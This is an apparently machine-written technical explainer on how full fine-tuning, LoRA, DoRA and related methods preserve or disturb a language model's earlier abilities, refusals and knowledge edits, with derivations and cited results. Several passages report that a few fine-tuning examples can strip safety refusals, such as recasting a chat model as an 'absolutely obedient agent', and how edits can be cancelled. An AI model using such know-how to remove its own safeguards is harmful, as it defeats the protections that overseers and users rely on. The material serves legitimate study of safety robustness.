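# Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA: which earlier behaviors survive

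## Weight updates and the behaviors they may disturb

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of data. Developers fine-tune language models to adapt them to a particular job, such as solving math problems or answering medical questions, usually with far less data than the original training used. Fine-tuning can also damage the model's earlier abilities and behaviors. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often partial. A model fine-tuned on arithmetic may get worse at common-sense questions, and a chat model fine-tuned on everyday instructions may stop refusing requests for help with a crime.

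A prior behavior is anything the model did reliably before the fine-tuning in question. It can be a general ability such as common-sense reasoning, the refusal of harmful requests, or an edited fact, which someone wrote into the model through a targeted change to its weights.

Full fine-tuning trains every entry of the model's weight matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those matrices and trains a small added correction that acts in only a few directions. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, trains the length of each weight column separately from its direction. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) disputes the common belief that LoRA forgets less because its correction is so restricted. The dispute is over whether the parameterization, the form in which a method writes its change to the weights, determines what the model loses. The number of directions in which the change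 acts, its size, or its overlap with earlier changes might predict the loss better. Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, so it provides little direct information about the largest commercial systems.

### What an update does to a matrix

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers. A weight matrix $W$ in one of those layers multiplies an input vector $x$ to give $y = Wx$, where each number in $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used throughout this literature, many of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, or almost 17 million weights each.

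Fine-tuning replaces the original matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + \Delta W$. The difference $\Delta W$ is the weight update, and the same input now gives

$$Wx = W_0x + \Delta W x,$$

the old output plus a correction. Where $\Delta W x$ is close to zero, the matrix treats the input as it did before. A prior behavior is in danger when its inputs lie along directions on which the update acts strongly.

Singular value decomposition finds those directions. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

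$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values, ordered by convention from largest to smallest. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions.

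The rank of an update is the number of pieces with a strength above zero, $\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) = \#\{i : \sigma_i > 0\}$. In practice this count can be misleading, since an update may have thousands of nonzero singular values of which a handful do nearly all the work. Effective rank corrects for that. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, count the directions needed to reach 90% of the update's energy, the sum of its squared singular values:

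$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \ \ge\ 0.9 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big\}.$$

Other papers define effective rank differently, so values from different papers are not directly comparable. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use a measure from signal processing based on how evenly the singular values are spread. Liu and colleagues report a "stable rank", the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

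Size has two common measures as well. The Frobenius norm, $\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, is the total size of the update over all directions. The spectral norm, $\|\Delta W\|_2 = \sigma_1$, is its strength in the strongest direction, and so the most by which it can stretch an input of length 1. Two updates of equal total size can differ a great deal here:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
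| Singular values | one of 4 | sixteen of 1 |
| Rank | 1 | 16 |
| Directions for 90% of the energy | 1 | 15 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the original matrix has a largest singular value of 3, and both updates act along directions in which it had little effect. Update A then produces the largest singular value of the updated matrix. Update B's sixteen directions rank among the weaker ones, so inspecting only the largest singular values would miss them. Shuttleworth and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the intruder dimensions they found in LoRA-tuned models, which are strong singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. A and B should do similar damage if forgetting depends on an update's total size, but A should do more if it depends on the strongest direction.

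### Where an update points

Neither norm tells whether two updates touch the same directions. For that, researchers take the strongest directions of each update, collect them as the columns of two matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and compute the subspace overlap. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a given group of directions.) With $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions, the version in Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, is

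$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

It equals 0 when the two sets of directions are orthogonal, that is, perpendicular throughout, and 1 when they span the same subspace.

Measured overlaps should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of its squared length in a given 16-dimensional subspace, because the squared length is on average spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular axes and only 16 of them belong to the subspace. Two unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of 0.004, so a measured overlap of 0.04 is small but about ten times what chance would give.

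Principal angles carry the same information in finer detail. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the next is the smallest angle among the directions that remain, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of the matrix that compares the two sets:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_1^\top Q_2).$$

For subspaces of equal dimension, the overlap is the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) averages the principal angles between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This measures how far the model's internal representations have turned, not whether two weight updates share directions.

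Geometry also leaves out how much the model cares, so to speak, about each direction. Some directions in weight space can move a long way with little effect on the output, while in others a small step changes it sharply. Fisher information records this sensitivity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient for one example, a list of how strongly the loss responds to each weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples. (Loss is the training error; for a language model it is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability.) Liu and colleagues use $F$ to estimate forgetting. After long pretraining, the average slope of the loss on the old data is close to zero, so for a small update the rise in that loss comes mostly from curvature, and $F$ serves as an approximation to the curvature. The estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)^\top F\, \mathrm{vec}(\Delta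 W)$, where $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the matrix out as one long vector. Doubling an update quadruples the predicted damage, but a large update along flat directions can still cost less than a small one along a steep direction.

### How researchers measure survival

General ability is the easiest of the three to test. Biderman and colleagues average a model's accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag (pick the plausible continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science). Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so other researchers track the loss on text similar to the original training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in this loss, which can show damage before any benchmark answer changes.

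The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The requests come from collections such as AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Deciding what counts as a refusal is harder, and papers use different methods. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Ponkshe and colleagues instead have a language model score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have two language models judge whether each response is a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. For the LoRA-tuned models, the two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a response complied.

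The label for incoherent text helps distinguish a loss of capability from a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, but Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of their single-letter replies as unsafe. A list of refusal phrases would also misclassify them, since a single letter contains no apology. The researchers also found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

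A knowledge edit is a targeted change to the weights that makes the model state a new fact, such as that a company has moved its headquarters. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) scores edits on efficacy (whether the model states the new fact), paraphrase (whether it still does so when the question is worded differently) and neighborhood (whether unrelated facts are intact). To measure whether edits survive, researchers fine-tune the edited model on something else and test the edits again. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) does this for full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. In one of its results, after 1,000 edits to the small model GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points because some edits that had failed began to work. The net change in the success rate can therefore hide the loss of other edits. *Retention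 analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also measures the retention of facts from the original training as a control, which helps to distinguish the fragility of edits from general forgetting.

### Erased or overridden

When a model fails a test of an earlier behavior after fine-tuning, the behavior may have been erased or overridden. An erased behavior is gone from the weights, and the model would have to learn it again. If the behavior was overridden, the model still holds the knowledge it depends on, but the update makes the model produce a different output. The two cases call for different repairs but look the same in a refusal rate or a benchmark score.

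If a little training brings a behavior back, fine-tuning may have suppressed it rather than erased it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, likewise take the quick return of refusals as a sign that the relevant representations survive. However, ten refusals might also just teach a new habit of refusing.

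The objection does not apply to a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining came at the end of the training on new people. The retraining did not include the answers to the tested questions, so the model must still have had those facts.

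Cao and colleagues fitted probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight original chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 fine-tuned versions of these models. At the last token (word fragment) of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. Probes can detect information in the activations, but they can't establish whether the model uses it.

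The most direct test alters the update itself. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 2 1B on new facts until its recall of old ones collapsed. They then subtracted the strongest singular direction from the update of every weight matrix in its main layers, and most of the lost recall returned. Subtracting a random direction of the same norm had no effect, so in this case the recovery depended on the direction removed rather than its size. A slower decline remained after the repair. Palit and colleagues attribute it to changes specific to individual facts, which does look like erasure. One run can evidently cause both recoverable loss and erasure, although they tested only one pretrained model.

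### Why comparisons have to be matched

A low forgetting score means little without a measure of how much the model learned, since a model that is never updated forgets nothing. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small language model, on several tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9% on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6%. But LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so some of its advantage in retention may reflect weaker learning.

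*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) includes a comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B after both had learned the new task about equally well. On the knowledge test MMLU, each method learned 168 new answers, while full fine-tuning forgot 188 old ones and LoRA forgot 176. On medical questions, full fine-tuning learned 191 and forgot 264, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286. Neither test shows the large gap between the methods found in the BERT experiment.

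Even when models do equally well on the new task, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can affect how well they keep earlier abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of a billion parameters each at several learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, higher rates left the models worse at general tasks. This complicates comparisons between full fine-tuning and LoRA, because Biderman and colleagues put LoRA's best learning rate at about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA may learn too little if both methods use the same rate, but using each method's best rate mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the rate.

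Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate for each method and plotted learning against forgetting for every checkpoint. When they kept only the rate that was best for learning, LoRA appeared to forget less, as in earlier work. When they included all the rates, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found that LoRA forgot less even at equal task accuracy, but they also found that it forgot more than full fine-tuning when LoRA's learning rate was high.

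The number of steps can mislead in the same way. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts collapsed early, recovered as the model learned arbitrary new facts, and later eroded. The same run would therefore show a much larger loss if stopped at the bottom of the collapse than if stopped during the recovery.

Researchers studying refusals have been slower to compare methods under matched conditions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the published tests of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known LoRA variants meant to preserve safety, differ in the layers trained, learning rate, number of passes through the data, harmful questions and judge. They propose first setting a performance target on the new task, then comparing safety only among models tuned to meet it.

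## What full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA can each change

A matched comparison shows what each method did to one model on one dataset. A method's formula determines which weight updates it can produce, whatever the data. This set of possible updates is the method's reach. If no update within reach can alter a behavior, the behavior survives every run. Otherwise, its survival depends on the data, the learning rate and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

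### Full fine-tuning and unused input directions

Full fine-tuning can turn $W_0$ into any other matrix of the same shape, so its reach excludes nothing. With the simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, it still leaves some inputs alone. Suppose an input $x$ arrives at a matrix and gives $y = Wx$, and let $\delta$ list how strongly the loss responds to each number in $y$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $x_j$ and feeds into $y_i$, so the loss responds to that weight at the rate $\delta_i x_j$. Together these rates form an outer product,

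$$G = \delta x^\top,$$

which is a matrix of rank one. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for a single layer and point out that it holds for any fully connected layer, where $\delta$ comes back from the layers above. Gradients from different inputs add up. With learning rate $\eta$, the update after many steps is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t \sum_j \delta_{t,j}\, x_{t,j}^\top,$$

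where $x_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th training input as it reached this matrix at step $t$.

If an input $z$ is perpendicular to all of these training inputs, every term of $\Delta W z$ contains a factor $x_{t,j}^\top z = 0$, so the matrix's output for $z$ does not change. Saha and colleagues built a training method on this fact. After a network learns one task, they collect the strongest directions of the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $M$. On later tasks, they replace each gradient $G$ with $G - GMM^\top$, which removes the part that acts on those directions. They tested the method on image classification.

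Without such a projection, old behaviors have little protection. Each token of training text supplies one input, and 4,096 independent inputs are enough to use every direction in a 4,096-dimensional input space, so several pages of text could leave none unused. An old behavior may still have some protection if its inputs lie along directions that the new data used only weakly.

The exact result fails for Adam and its variant AdamW, which researchers usually use to fine-tune language models. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by practically the same amount. Suppose the only training input is $x = (2, 1)$, so that $z = (1, -2)$ is an unused direction. Plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix by a multiple of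 $(2, 1)$, which doesn't affect the response to $z$ because $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-2) = 0$. Adam's first step changes each row by a multiple of $(1, 1)$, which does change the response because $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-2) = -1$. Adam preserves the response only to unused coordinates. If an input entry is zero throughout training, the weights that multiply it never get a gradient, so Adam leaves them unchanged. AdamW changes even those weights, because its weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

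*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves that the difference can persist to the end of training. The proof uses a linear classifier with more features than examples, trained from zero. Plain gradient methods keep its weights within the span of the examples, the set of vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. On a dataset constructed for the proof, adaptive methods such as Adam converge to a solution outside the span that labels every new example positive. Plain gradient descent makes no errors on the same data, provided there are more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones. The adaptive methods' failure is one of generalization, in a setting far simpler than a language model, but a solution outside the span of the new data can also change the weights in directions that data never used.

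### LoRA's exact guarantee

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing $W_0$ and writing the tuned matrix as

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

For an $m$ by $n$ matrix, $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, so $BA$ is also $m$ by $n$ but has a rank of at most $r$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model is unchanged at first. At $r = 16$, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues mainly wanted this saving. With $r = 4$ and only two kinds of matrix adapted, they cut the stored size of a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

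The formula also protects some inputs. If $Ax = 0$, then

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax) = 0,$$

and the matrix responds to $x$ exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The inputs with this property form the null space of $A$. Since $A$ has only 16 rows, its null space has at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee holds for any data, any optimizer and any number of steps, as long as $A$ is the matrix at the end of training. LoRA's outputs obey a similar limit. Every change to the output is a combination of the 16 columns of $B$, so the component of the output perpendicular to those columns stays the same for every input.

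Real inputs seldom satisfy $Ax = 0$ exactly. The gradient for $A$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}B^\top\delta x^\top$, so plain gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of $A$. An old behavior whose inputs resemble the new training data is therefore more likely to change than it would be if its inputs were random directions. A moderate update would barely affect a random direction, because it would lie almost entirely outside the 16 dimensions on which $A$ acts.

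LoRA also lacks the protection that plain gradient descent gives to unused directions under full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive LoRA's first step. Because $B$ is zero, $A$ gets no gradient yet and keeps its random starting value $A_0$, while $B$ moves to $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA_0^\top$. The first update is therefore

$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2 G A_0^\top A_0,$$

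where full fine-tuning would have made the update $-\eta G$. For an input $z$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, $Gz = 0$. But multiplying $z$ by $A_0^\top A_0$ first gives a different vector, which usually does overlap with the training inputs. LoRA can thus alter the response to an input that full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent would have spared. What it spares at this step is the null space of $A_0$, and chance decides which inputs lie there.

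Even if an input lies in the null space of $A$ at one adapted matrix, the model's response may still change. Changes in earlier layers may alter the input before it arrives, and later layers may process the same output differently. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how tokens draw on one another, and froze the rest of each layer, but the frozen matrices may still receive changed inputs. For a behavior to survive with certainty, $Ax = 0$ has to hold at every adapted matrix and for every token of the prompt and the original answer. Each layer, starting from the first, then receives exactly its old input, and the model responds as before.

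### Cancelling an edit with a single direction

The rank limit restricts how many directions LoRA can change, but it does not restrict which ones. Suppose someone has edited a fact by adding a rank-one matrix, so that fine-tuning starts from

$$W_e = W_0 + ab^\top.$$

Here $b$ is an input direction associated with a company's name, and $a$ shifts the output toward the company's new city. LoRA with $r = 1$ can reach the setting $B = -a/\alpha$ and $A = b^\top$, which gives

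$$W' = W_0 + ab^\top + \alpha\Big(-\frac{a}{\alpha}\Big)b^\top = W_0.$$

The edit is completely gone. The null-space guarantee does not protect it, because the guarantee covers only inputs with $b^\top x = 0$, which the edit never affected.

The same construction can cancel a change of any rank up to $r$, but LoRA cannot fully cancel an edit of higher rank. For example, if an edit has sixteen equal singular values, a rank-4 update can remove at most a quarter of its squared Frobenius norm. However, a model may stop outputting the new fact well before the edit has disappeared from its weights, and an update can also override the fact without cancelling any of the edit. The rank-one example shows that low rank alone can't protect a behavior that depends on only a few directions. It doesn't predict how often edits vanish, because training on unrelated data doesn't particularly push the update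 toward $-ab^\top$.

### The scaling factor

LoRA's factor of $\alpha/r$ has a side effect that matters when researchers compare ranks. If the entries of $A_0$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $A_0^\top A_0$ equals $r\sigma^2 I$ on average over random starts, where $I$ is the identity matrix. LoRA's first plain gradient step is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W] = -\eta\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\alpha^2}{r}\,G.$$

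This points in the same direction as the full fine-tuning step but shrinks as the rank grows. Raising the rank from 4 to 2,048 at the same $\alpha$ makes it 512 times smaller.

Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, replaced $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, so $r$ cancels in the average step. This variant, rsLoRA, can reach exactly the same weight changes as LoRA, since a larger $B$ can make up for a smaller factor. Kalajdzievski proves that as $r$ grows to infinity, only a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ keeps the adapter's outputs and gradients from exploding or vanishing. The theorem assumes that the quality of what the model learns does not change with rank, so the practical benefit had to be tested.

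The test used Llama 2, 20,000 instruction-following examples and six ranks from 4 to 2,048. With $\alpha/r$, the loss was about the same at every rank, and some of the larger ranks did slightly worse. With $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, higher ranks reached a lower loss. Raising the learning rate of ordinary LoRA at rank 4 did not lower its loss to the level those higher ranks reached, so the extra rank itself was useful once training could use it. A study that raises the rank under $\alpha/r$ and finds little change in forgetting may therefore also have weakened the training signal. At $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 256$, the two scaling factors differ by a factor of 16.

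### DoRA rescales every column

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, start from the observation that any column of a matrix has a length and a direction. DoRA trains the lengths as a separate list of numbers $m$ and uses LoRA to change the directions. With LoRA's scaling factor absorbed into $B$, the tuned matrix has columns

$$w'_j = m_j\,\frac{(W_0 + BA)_j}{\|(W_0 + BA)_j\|},$$

where the subscript $j$ picks out a column. Dividing by the length leaves a column of length 1, and $m_j$ then sets its new length. Multiplying each column by its own number is the same as multiplying the whole matrix on the right by a diagonal matrix $D$, so

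$$W' = (W_0 + BA)D, \qquad D_{jj} = \frac{m_j}{\|(W_0 + BA)_j\|}.$$

At the start, $BA = 0$ and $m_j$ is the original length of column $j$, so $D$ is the identity. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $m$ adds 4,096 trainable numbers to LoRA's 131,072. DoRA can produce every update that LoRA can at the same rank, including the rank-one cancellation, because setting $m$ to the column lengths of $W_0 + BA$ makes $D$ the identity and reduces the formula to LoRA.

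Subtracting the original matrix separates the two sources of change:

$$\Delta W = W_0(D - I) + BAD.$$

The second term has rank at most $r$, but the first has no such limit. If $W_0$ has full rank and no diagonal entry of $D$ equals 1, then $W_0(D - I)$ also has full rank. Adding a matrix of rank 16 can lower that rank by at most 16, so the update has rank at least 4,080, and typically the full 4,096.

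A small example shows the effect without any contribution from $BA$. Let

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W_0$, $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 5)$, both have length 5. If DoRA sets both lengths to 10 and $A = 0$, then $BA = 0$ and every entry of the matrix doubles, so $\Delta W = W_0$, which has rank 2. Every input satisfies $Ax = 0$, yet the output for every nonzero input changes, so DoRA lacks LoRA's guarantee that such inputs keep their outputs. Here the outputs double in length but keep their directions. If only the first column doubles, directions can change too. For example, the input $(1, 1)$ then gives $(6, 13)$ instead of $(3, 9)$.

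If DoRA's update has full rank, the matrix's output changes for every nonzero input. The update is still heavily constrained, since 135,168 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. *BoRA* (2024) points out that $m$ acts only on columns, so it cannot rescale the rows independently.

Software may use a different convention. *Scaling DoRA* (Zelenin and Zhuravlyova, 2026) describes the method with row-wise lengths, which puts the diagonal matrix on the left, giving $W' = D(W_0 + BA)$. An input with $Ax = 0$ then gives $DW_0x$, the old output with each entry rescaled. This version also lacks LoRA's guarantee, and its updates can also have full rank.

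### Orthogonal fine-tuning keeps the singular values

Orthogonal fine-tuning, another alternative to LoRA, allows almost the opposite kind of change to DoRA's rescaling. It multiplies the original matrix by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. In terms of the singular value decomposition $W_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values,

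$$W' = RW_0 = (RU)\Sigma V^\top.$$

The singular values, the input directions $V$ and all column lengths stay the same, and only the output directions turn. A quarter turn of the example matrix gives columns $(-4, 3)$ and $(-5, 0)$, which still have length 5.

A rotation keeps the singular values of $W_0$ but can still change the layer's output substantially. The quarter turn rotates every output by 90 degrees, so the layers above receive something quite different. The update is $(R - I)W_0$, which can have full rank and a Frobenius norm up to twice that of $W_0$. A rotation cannot make some changes that are easy for LoRA, such as exactly cancelling most rank-one edits, because adding $ab^\top$ normally changes the singular values and no rotation can change them back. The model could still lose the edited fact if the rotation moved the output away from the new city.

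The table compares the methods for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at $r = 16$. The count for orthogonal fine-tuning assumes an unrestricted rotation.

| Method | Tuned matrix | Trainable numbers | Highest rank of the update | Inputs guaranteed the same response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $W_0 + \Delta W$ | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | none |
| LoRA | $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | 131,072 | 16 | all with $Ax = 0$ |
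| rsLoRA | $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}BA$ | 131,072 | 16 | all with $Ax = 0$ |
| DoRA | $(W_0 + BA)D$ | 135,168 | 4,096 | none |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | $RW_0$ | 8,386,560 | 4,096 | none |

### Lengths and directions after training

These entries follow from the formulas alone. Which of the possible updates training selects is a matter for measurement, and the DoRA paper contains an early attempt. Liu and colleagues studied VL-BART, a model for images and text, after fine-tuning on four image-text tasks. They compared each column $w_j$ of the original matrices with its tuned version $w'_j$, and averaged two quantities over the $k$ columns:

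$$\Delta M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \big|\,\|w'_j\| - \|w_j\|\,\big|, \qquad \Delta D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \big(1 - \cos(w'_j, w_j)\big).$$

$\Delta M$ measures how much the columns' lengths changed, and $\Delta D$ measures how far the columns turned. There was one pair of values for each layer at each of four checkpoints. For the query matrices in the attention mechanism, the correlation between $\Delta M$ and $\Delta D$ was −0.62 under full fine-tuning, −0.31 under DoRA and +0.83 under LoRA.

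The DoRA paper attributes the contrast to learning capacity. According to the paper, full fine-tuning can change length a lot and direction only a little, or the reverse, while LoRA has trouble changing one without the other. LoRA's formula supports part of this explanation, because rescaling all 4,096 columns by different amounts takes an update of full or nearly full rank, which LoRA at rank 16 cannot produce. But it can rescale up to 16 columns without changing any column's direction, so the formula does not force a positive correlation between changes in length and direction.

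Differences in update size could also produce a positive correlation between changes in length and direction. If we add a perpendicular vector of length 1 to the column $(3, 4)$, the column's length grows by 0.10 and $1 - \cos$ rises to 0.02. With a perpendicular vector of length 2, the figures are 0.39 and 0.07. Both are larger because the update is larger. Among updates of equal size, the correlation tends to be negative, because the more of an update lies along the old column, the less is left to turn it. Liu and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain DoRA's negative correlation. We can't tell from the signs of the correlations alone whether they reflect a limit of the method or uneven update sizes across layers and checkpoints.

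The correlations also don't measure forgetting. The DoRA paper mainly compares the methods on new tasks, where DoRA often learned more than LoRA. On LLaMA-7B, DoRA averaged 78.4% over eight commonsense datasets, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, and it still reached 77.5% at half the rank. A comparison of forgetting at equal rank may therefore involve models that have learned different amounts.

Changing how DoRA computes gradients can also change the path training takes without changing which matrices it can reach. The exact gradient for DoRA's directions has no component along the current column, because only $m$ can change the column's length. To save memory, Liu and colleagues treat the column length in the denominator as a constant when they compute gradients, which restores that component. Memory use on LLaMA-7B fell by about 24%, and accuracy differed by only 0.2 points.

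The updates that training finds may use much less than the formula allows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found that full fine-tuning spread its energy over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, many more than a typical LoRA rank but far fewer than the thousands available. For DoRA, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova report that the scaling factors, the entries of $D$, concentrate near 1 in practice. If all of them lie within 1% of 1, then

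$$\|W_0(D - I)x\| \le 0.01\,\|W_0\|_2\,\|x\|,$$

so the rescaling can change the output by at most 1% of the largest response that $W_0$ can give to an input of that length. An update can then have full rank on paper while $BA$ supplies most of its strength in the strongest directions.

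## How few directions a change of behavior needs

LoRA at a low rank often learns a new task about as well as full fine-tuning, so many tasks must have solutions that use few directions. Before LoRA existed, researchers were already measuring how few with the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of free parameters with which training still reaches a set share of full performance. If a model needs very few free parameters to learn a behavior, it might also need very few to lose one, and a rank limit would then do little to protect earlier behaviors.

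### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the measurement for networks trained from scratch. They put all $D$ weights of a network into one long vector $\theta_0$ and froze it. They then drew a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, froze that too, and trained only a list $z$ of $d$ numbers, starting from zero:

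$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Each trained number moves all the weights at once along a fixed random direction. Li and colleagues repeated the training with a larger and larger count of these numbers, $d$, until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of a normally trained one. The smallest $d$ that reaches this level is called $d_{90}$. They had also tried to measure the dimension for 100%, but it varied widely because tiny differences in accuracy changed the result.

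"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" uses a toy problem to explain why random directions can work. A model has 1,000 weights, and the task requires only that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. A random 10-dimensional subspace almost surely meets this set, as a random line in ordinary space almost surely meets a given plane. For a flat solution set, the intrinsic dimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set, here 10, so a low intrinsic dimension means that solutions are plentiful.

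A network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 trained numbers to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 versions of this network, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of trained numbers needed, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33. Memorizing random labels for 50,000 of the same images took 190,000 trained numbers, or 3.8 per label. A network with 1.25 million weights needed more than 500,000 trained numbers to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

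Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. Storing $P$ for RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, would have taken 1.42 terabytes at $d = 1{,}000$, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the matrix. They also used some of the $d$ numbers to scale the update in each layer. The two tasks were MRPC, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, with about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, deciding whether two questions mean the same, with about 363,000.

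| Model | $d_{90}$ on MRPC | $d_{90}$ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

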